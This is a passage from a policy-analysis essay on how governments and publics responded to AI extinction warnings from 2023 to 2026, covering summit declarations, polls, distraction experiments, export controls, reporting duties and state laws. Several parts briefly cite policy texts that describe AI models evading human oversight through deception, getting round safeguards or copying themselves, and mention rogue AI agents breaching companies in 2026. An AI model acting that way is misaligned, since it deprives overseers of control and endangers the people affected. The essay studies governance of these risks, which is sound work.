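The most defensible reading is between the two. The governments accepted that the most capable AI might cause a catastrophe, through malice or by accident. They did not accept that AI might end humanity, that this risk should come before other dangers, or that it justified more than research, testing and cooperation. The Declaration therefore falls short of securitization, which requires acceptance of both a threat to survival and measures beyond normal politics. It does not even call reducing the risk a "global priority", which was all that the people who signed the extinction statement in May had asked for.

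### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have issued declarations at three more summits, and these help show how much the 2023 wording meant to the countries that agreed to it.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Gravest danger described | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
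| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | "broad range of risks" | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | Models might "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | No severe danger; a brief mention of safety | None |
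| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | None in the revised draft | None in the revised draft |

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". At Bletchley, safety alone had been the main theme. The leaders also promised to protect "democratic values", a commitment China would have been very unlikely to sign.

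The next day's ministerial statement was much more specific than anything from 2023. Ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, and listed ways it might do so, such as deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. This restored some of what negotiators had removed from the Bletchley draft, namely the idea that AI systems might do things people did not want.

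They also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. But they wrote of guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks" too, much as Harris had six months earlier.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 25 endorsed this statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Their acceptance of a clearer account of the danger is the best evidence that most of them had meant something by the Declaration. China, Brazil and Ireland did not endorse the statement, though this does not show that they disagreed with it. For China, the vaguer Declaration is therefore the only evidence of what it would accept jointly with the United States.

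At the third summit, in Paris, JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, and safety almost dropped out of the declaration. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that even "a modest mention of safety" in an early draft ended up weaker. China signed the declaration, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, the host of the first summit. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", The Guardian reported, and was "not aware of the US reasons" for refusing. Britain did back a separate statement on cybersecurity. Its refusal to sign the declaration is poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about AI, because signing did not require affirming the dangers named at Bletchley.

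The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had far more supporters. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later put the total at 91. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune (2026), as did Britain, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

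The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, gives a good idea of what attracted them. It is mostly about spreading access to AI, training workers and saving energy. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety" or "catastrophic". In its section on security, the draft says that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important, and it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the draft mentions humanity, but only as the beneficiary of AI.

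## Did the public accept the warnings, and did they crowd out other harms?

The governments at Bletchley accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe, but not that this danger should take priority over others. Similarly, many people told pollsters in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity, but almost nobody called it the most important issue in politics.

Critics feared that talk of extinction would distract from the harm AI was already doing. Experiments on individual readers mostly count against that fear. It is much harder to find out whether the warnings took lawmakers', editors' and funders' time away from those harms.

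### Why polls on extinction gave such different results

In early April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. An earlier question had mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have influenced the answers. YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 adult citizens, moved that question later in the survey and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

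The result was stable, but the question may have created some of the concern. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, a lower figure than for AI alone. It should be at least as high, so naming a specific cause seems to make people more worried.

More people agreed when polls used milder wording. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in mid-May, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure (The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*). In July, 76% of 1,001 American voters told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for policies against catastrophic AI risks, paid for that poll and published it in *Poll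 Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. But the wording alone could explain much of the difference, because a person can easily believe that AI "could eventually" be a threat without being concerned that it will kill everyone.

Questions about probability were even less reliable. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated from an April survey that 66% of American adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June they asked instead for a percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common was about 1%. Americans had probably not become so much more pessimistic in two months. People asked for a number between 0 and 100 may choose one that sounds cautious.

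AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, argues that the public's actual estimate of the risk must be far below 15%, because people consider several other threats bigger. This assumes that people's estimates are consistent with one another, which they may not be, but it is still a good reason not to quote the 15% as what Americans believe.

### How many people agreed with the extinction statement

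Several pollsters asked respondents about the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word, which makes their results easier to compare. Elsey and Moss did so on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its publication. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute included it in the July poll. In October, to prepare for the Bletchley summit, the British government had Deltapoll ask about it in nine countries. The government published the results in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*.

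*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the highest agreement, from a much smaller survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Attendees rated their agreement with the sentence on a five-point scale before and after the talk. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

| Respondents | Date | Share who agreed |
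|---|---|---|
| 2,407 US adults | 2–3 June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters | 18–21 July 2023 | 70% |
| About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 9–13 October 2023 | From 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book talk | 11 March 2026 | 93% before, 96% after |

The survey in the last row provides almost no evidence about the public, because people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity was about 50%. Nate Soares, who analysed the survey with Greg Kestin, also gave the talk and co-wrote the book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the possibility that the audience felt pressure to agree with the talk.

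Their survey is more useful as a small test of persuasion. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. An hour of argument can apparently raise newcomers' estimates, at least when they are asked the same evening.

In the nine-country poll, no more than 13% of respondents in any country disagreed with the warning. In Germany, 40% agreed, so nearly half took neither side. The German public had not rejected the warning, but many people probably had no opinion about it.

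The statement also named no policy, so people could agree with it without endorsing any particular measure. Elsey and Moss warned that people who support it may not support the measures that would make AI a priority comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

### A danger but not a priority

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned about two-thirds of respondents, and pandemics and climate change each concerned just over half. AI was only slightly ahead of an act of God, which concerned 42%.

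Americans considered AI much less important than ordinary political issues. In Gallup polling cited by AI Impacts, fewer than 1% called it the most important issue. Even the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had reason to find voters alarmed, wrote that AI was "less salient" than other topics. Elsey and Moss estimated that 68% of American adults worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all.

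Many people still see AI as a danger but don't treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list.

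Some voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were still more interested in prices or immigration. Some may have had a distant century in mind, doubted that politicians could do anything, or given a pollster an answer they did not really believe. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, suggested that the danger stays theoretical until people notice AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

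Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public communication about AI, add psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives. They conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

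The public was nonetheless willing to accept strong measures. In April 2023 YouGov tested three descriptions of a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% when the question cited the letter's signers, and 60% when it also cited their critics. Governments never proposed such a pause, even though most respondents supported one. Politicians are unlikely to lose many votes by ignoring a popular policy on a subject few voters care about.

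### Concern from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race several times, so its figures are the best available guide to change over time. YouGov (2023) repeated the question less than three weeks after Bletchley. MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2026) published another in the spring.

| Date | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
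| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

American concern did not rise between the first and second of these polls, although in that time hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, Guterres and Sunak repeated it, and 28 countries met at Bletchley. Elsey and Moss also found almost no change in daily worry between mid-April, before the statement's release, and early June, after it. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference.

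These comparisons suggest that the more official warnings that followed the March letter persuaded few additional Americans. They cannot show whether the letter itself had any effect, because YouGov first asked its question after the letter appeared.

Newer polls contain some alarming numbers, but most used different wording. In October 2025, a majority of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both beliefs could be true if people use AI as a weapon, but it is at least as likely that many respondents agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

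Pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the industry. About two-thirds of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

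At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The closest question from 2023 is the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's, which also asked what AI "could" do and got a yes from 76%. It is a better comparison than YouGov's 45% in April, which would suggest a large increase. Asked to choose, 52% in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. A slim majority was therefore closer to Kamala Harris's account of the danger than to the fear of losing control.

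The evidence of change is better for liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. In 2023 the right was more worried than the left, though only slightly in some polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of Trump voters saw a threat, compared with 60% of Biden voters.

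### What AI experts believed

Experts' estimates were lower than the public's apparent ones, but high for a risk of this kind. About half of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Kestin and Soares give the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

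These figures support the Center for AI Safety's claim that concern went well beyond a few "doomers", but they do not show that the researchers would put extinction first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, asked which three kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, disinformation at 22.1%, and dangerous AI capabilities at 21.6%. Much of what people who fear extinction have in mind would happen after 2030, so the low score for dangerous capabilities is weak evidence about longer-term fears.

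Experts also disagreed about which mistake the public was making. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent thought the biggest risk was that people dismissed catastrophe as impossible, while another said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### Testing the distraction claim on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The first was in February with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

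Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

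Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, in points. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, enough for several to look significant by chance.

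| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of immediate harm in five of the six comparisons, though only one of those increases was significant.

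The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). Critics would predict this result, and it was larger than most of the others. It did not reappear in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement in a category instead of one. The plausible range implied by Study 3's figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which includes a small distraction effect but not one as big as in Study 2. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its conclusion that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

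An earlier experiment had a similar result. Häggström reports that Friedrich (2023) found that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics.

### Limits of the experiments

The critics' argument was about scarce attention. A newspaper that runs one story on its front page, for example, has to leave another out. Hoes and Gilardi's main results come from ratings, which don't involve that trade-off, because a participant can give extinction and discrimination nine points each. They also had some participants rank the risks, which does force a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

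The experiments also measured opinions right after a single set of headlines, so they cannot show the effect of months of coverage. By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of warnings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

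National polls suggest that concern about extinction and concern about present harms can grow together. In mid-2025, YouGov found more Americans concerned about extinction than in March, and slightly more who were very concerned about particular harms. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Improvements in AI probably caused both increases, so these trends do not show that one concern feeds the other. But the public was clearly still worried about present harms. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 54% about privacy, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. Even the reinforcement of social biases, which ranked lowest of the fifteen harms listed, worried twice as many people as extinction did.

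### Attention in institutions

A lawmaker could care about biased algorithms as much as ever and still spend the year on frontier models, so researchers have to count what institutions did to detect such a shift. Häggström summarises an attempt by Grunewald (2023), who compared various signs of attention to AI ethics before and after the warnings of spring 2023. AI ethics appeared to have gained substantially in attention and resources during the rest of that year.

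Grants are one sign that the extinction warnings did not crowd out concern about other harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's previous grant to the group, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have settled on this one before the extinction statement appeared. Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights in July and on deepfakes in September, which they might not have done if their work on AI had dealt only with extinction.

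None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had made AI a major news story, and attention to nearly every AI topic was growing, so AI ethics could have gained attention in 2023 and still have gained less than it otherwise would. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point against the critics, who would need to show that talk of extinction caused the neglect they complain about.

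The Bletchley summit had the agenda that most clearly favoured the gravest risks. Three of its four roundtables on the dangers of frontier AI covered misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered harm to society. But Britain had left discrimination and misinformation to other forums, so the summit crowded out those harms only if the other forums did less about them as a result.

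*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as a reason to doubt that the warnings distract individuals from other harms, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

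Researchers could test whether the warnings drew government attention away from other harms by comparing the hearings, staff and budgets that governments gave to each kind of risk before and after May 2023. Ideally, they would also compare these changes with those in countries where the warnings received little coverage. The new AI safety institutes would be a good place to start.

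## Did extraordinary measures follow, or ordinary policy?

Between July 2023 and August 2024, governments collected safety promises from AI companies, founded institutes to test new models and brought the first broad law on AI into force. Critics faulted these measures for opposite reasons. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that existing rules do not address the danger of human extinction. Druzin had signed the May 2023 statement on that danger. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argues that President Biden went too far and stretched a Cold War law to regulate AI.

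### What would count as extraordinary

A measure counts as extraordinary here if the government justifies it by the threat to humanity and it either suspends normal rules or rights or cedes some of the country's sovereignty. A legal moratorium on training large models would have qualified, because it would have banned a lawful activity for the sake of everyone's survival. So would an international agency whose inspectors could enter a laboratory without the host government's permission.

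The second condition is needed because governments restrict companies for many reasons. Even a drastic ban on a sale is no evidence that a president accepted the warnings that AI threatens humanity if the ban was meant to keep a rival's army weak.

Floyd's standard is looser because it also counts emergency legislation applied to a new kind of problem and doesn't require a threat to humanity. This affects the verdict on one American measure, the duty to report on large AI models.

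| Measure | What it involved | Normal rules or rights suspended, or sovereignty ceded? | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 15, promised to test models before release and help people identify AI-generated content | No | Safety, security and public trust |
| US chip export controls, October 2023 | Companies needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and many other countries | Drastic limits on trade, under existing export law | National security |
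| UN advisory body, October 2023, and scientific panel, 2025 | Experts advise governments and summarise research | No | Benefits and risks for all countries |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI | No | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers had to report on their largest models | Disputed | National defence |
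| British and US AI safety institutes, November 2023 | Government staff test models with the developers' consent | No | Risks from advanced AI; in the US, a wider range of harms |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, in force August 2024 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks | No | Health, safety, rights and a single European market |

None of these measures meets both conditions, and most fall far short of the first. No law required the companies to keep their promises, and the British institute could test a model only if its developer agreed.

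*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the warnings loosened the rules. It compares AI with nuclear power, for which Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought experts should calculate such risks and society should decide which ones to accept. AI companies and safety organisations also invoked nuclear weapons, but no government set a comparable limit for AI, so developers set their own. According to the paper, talk of extinction and of an arms race with China then helped to justify putting unreliable systems into military use.

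There is a good case that AI has been treated more leniently than nuclear power. It is less clear that the extinction warnings caused this, because developers were already setting their own limits before 2023. The arms-race argument probably did more than those warnings to speed up military use of AI, and people can accept it without believing that AI could cause extinction.

The EU's AI Act is the strictest measure in the table that governments justified in general terms, but it went through the ordinary legislative process. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the warnings, and it came into force more than three years after the proposal. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models before the law was passed. These require developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations to test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

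Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address extinction, although it requires a way to switch off high-risk systems safely. They are right about the binding articles, but one of the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording on loss of control and mentions models that copy themselves. The worries of 2023 therefore appear in European law as reasons for routine testing.

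### The Defense Production Act and the reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that President Truman could expand American industry for the Korean War. It modelled the law on emergency powers from the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can use the Act to make companies put government contracts first, or to offer loans and subsidies that increase the supply of essential goods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Donald Trump used it to direct General Motors to make ventilators.

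Biden used a less famous part of the Act, the power to demand information. Section 4.2 of his order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are broad AI models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

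- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who owned the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was dozens of times more than Google had used for PaLM, and more than any model known at the time had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach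 10^26 operations.

Several details of the order match the fears behind the 2023 warnings. Companies had to report tests of whether a model could replicate itself or help someone make a biological weapon. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Druzin and colleagues overlook these passages when they write that the order was limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs.

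The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. According to the White House, developers had told the government about their test results, training plans and computing clusters by the order's first anniversary.

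There is a strong case that all this was ordinary policy. Nobody had to stop training, alter a model or wait for permission to release it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines have similar reporting duties, which need no securitization. The president can also use the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would require a declaration before the president could use the Act to put government contracts first, which shows that existing law does not require one. Recent presidents have used the Act for munitions, clean energy and mining, and Biden used it for baby formula.

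Mehra would answer that some of those uses were also improper. On her reading, Congress wrote the Act to increase the supply of physical goods in a crisis, whereas Biden used it to collect information about dangers that had not yet appeared. She concedes that he "plausibly derived" the power from the Act, which lets a president demand any report necessary or appropriate to enforce it. But she argues that this clause serves the rest of the Act, which is about production.

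If Mehra is right, Biden exceeded his legal authority, and the measure looks more extraordinary than its supporters would admit. Trump revoked the order before any court had decided the question. The measure also looks extraordinary by Floyd's standard if the Act counts as emergency legislation, since no president had previously used it to monitor the training of AI models. I would apply that standard more strictly, because Congress has let presidents use the Act in peacetime for decades.

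The reporting duty fails the second condition in any case, at least on its stated grounds. The Commerce Department justified the reports as necessary for national defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites were starting to rely on AI, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to know whether to "stimulate development" of such models, so the reports could have led to more advanced AI as easily as to less. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge, said the rule would help in "furthering America's technological leadership".

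These statements are weak evidence of what officials feared, because the Act allows a president to act only for national defence. An official who feared human extinction would have had to write much the same justification. Two days after Biden signed the order, Kamala Harris said that AI could endanger humanity's existence, but she did not use this to justify the reports.

Another part of the order did rely on a national emergency, which Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Under that emergency and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models.

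### The chip export controls

On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips, barring private companies from selling some of their most valuable products to willing buyers. The new rules covered chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier limits, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to prevent resale. No other measure that year did as much to limit who could train the most powerful models.

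The Commerce Department's export controls were unusually broad, which makes them the strongest evidence against the claim that only ordinary policy followed. But the legal method was familiar, since the US government has restricted exports for security reasons since the early Cold War and the department acted under a 2018 law.

Officials said they wanted the export controls to keep China's armed forces from using advanced AI, and they placed no limit on the size of the models that American companies could train. A government worried about AI as such would have had reason to restrict its own laboratories too. The first version of the controls came out in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter, so the 2023 warnings cannot have caused the policy.

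Later events fit this reading. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government would be unlikely to sell exemptions from a rule that it thought humanity's survival depended on. If threats to the nation counted, the chip controls would be the best candidate for an extraordinary measure.

### A pause, inspectors and a treaty

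The companies did not pause after the March 2023 letter, and no government required them to. The letter's deadline passed in September 2023 while several companies were training larger models.

The proposal for an agency like the IAEA was not adopted either. Guterres appointed 39 experts to his advisory body in October 2023. In their final report, a year later, they recommended a scientific panel instead of such an agency, but said that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members can summarise research, but they cannot inspect laboratories or issue binding orders.

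In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI that Druzin and colleagues call the first binding international treaty on AI's risks. It is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They combine the right to life in human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning and status. If the argument is correct, though, strict controls on AI would fulfil an existing duty and require no exception to the rules.

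One of the most drastic American proposals of this period was to speed up AI development. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount.

### Were the new institutions exceptional in themselves?

This test may set the bar too high, because technology policy is usually slow. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into law. Sunak announced a testing institute less than five months after the extinction statement, and the United States founded another within a week. Few technologies have received a dedicated government laboratory so quickly. The US Department of Commerce described its institute as the centre of the "whole-of-government approach" to testing advanced AI. By late 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and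 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to MacCarthy.

This was indeed unusual, and the speed is good evidence that governments gave AI a higher priority. But a government can move quickly without breaking rules. Britain needed no new law to hire researchers, and opening the institute took no rights away from companies. The Danish lockdown, by contrast, restricted what a whole population could do.

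The warnings also shared the credit with ChatGPT, which had made AI a subject for every government. Their influence varied a good deal from one measure to another:

- Britain's institute has the clearest link, because Sunak quoted the extinction statement in the speech that announced it. Even so, it grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, before the statement appeared.
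- The American voluntary commitments followed a meeting in early May between Harris and the heads of leading AI companies, according to the White House. That was after the pause letter but before the extinction statement.
- The G7 began the work that led to its code of conduct at its Hiroshima summit in May, also before the statement.
- Biden's reporting duty covered dangers that the signers had stressed, such as loss of control, but officials could have learned of these from researchers without any public campaign.

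Britain's institute would probably count as a completed securitization under Floyd's definition of success, but it would still not be an extraordinary measure.

### Revocation and new names

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (note in the U.S. Code). Later that month he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under it (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on quarterly reports. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so a new president could remove its basis by revoking the order.

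Both governments kept their institutes but dropped the word "safety" from the names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. MacCarthy argues that the institutes had concentrated on such risks from the start, and that the old name had misled people into thinking they worked mainly on extinction. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose job is to test models for national security risks and assess foreign AI systems.

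The EU postponed its law's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are mostly everyday uses such as software that sorts job applications. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Critics had feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from ordinary harms, and the protections against those harms did come later. But the EU delayed them because of pressure to reduce burdens on business, which had little to do with extinction.

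American states took up some of the regulation that the federal government had dropped. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as in Biden's order, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

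State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California law after Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. The center, which published the extinction statement, thus contributed to a binding law, although Wiener had to give up the earlier bill's liability rules to get it. The law is still ordinary policy, since a legislature passed it, a governor signed it, and it requires companies to publish documents.

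### What the incidents of 2026 changed

By mid-2026 governments were responding to newer events. On 2 June Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". PBS reported that Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

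This order is closer in form to traditional security policy than Biden's was. The National Security Agency uses a classified threshold to assess how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. They had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy is a classic sign of securitization, but the companies take part voluntarily, and the order presents the danger as a threat to American security.

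A cyber incident involving OpenAI also prompted a bill in the House of Representatives that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

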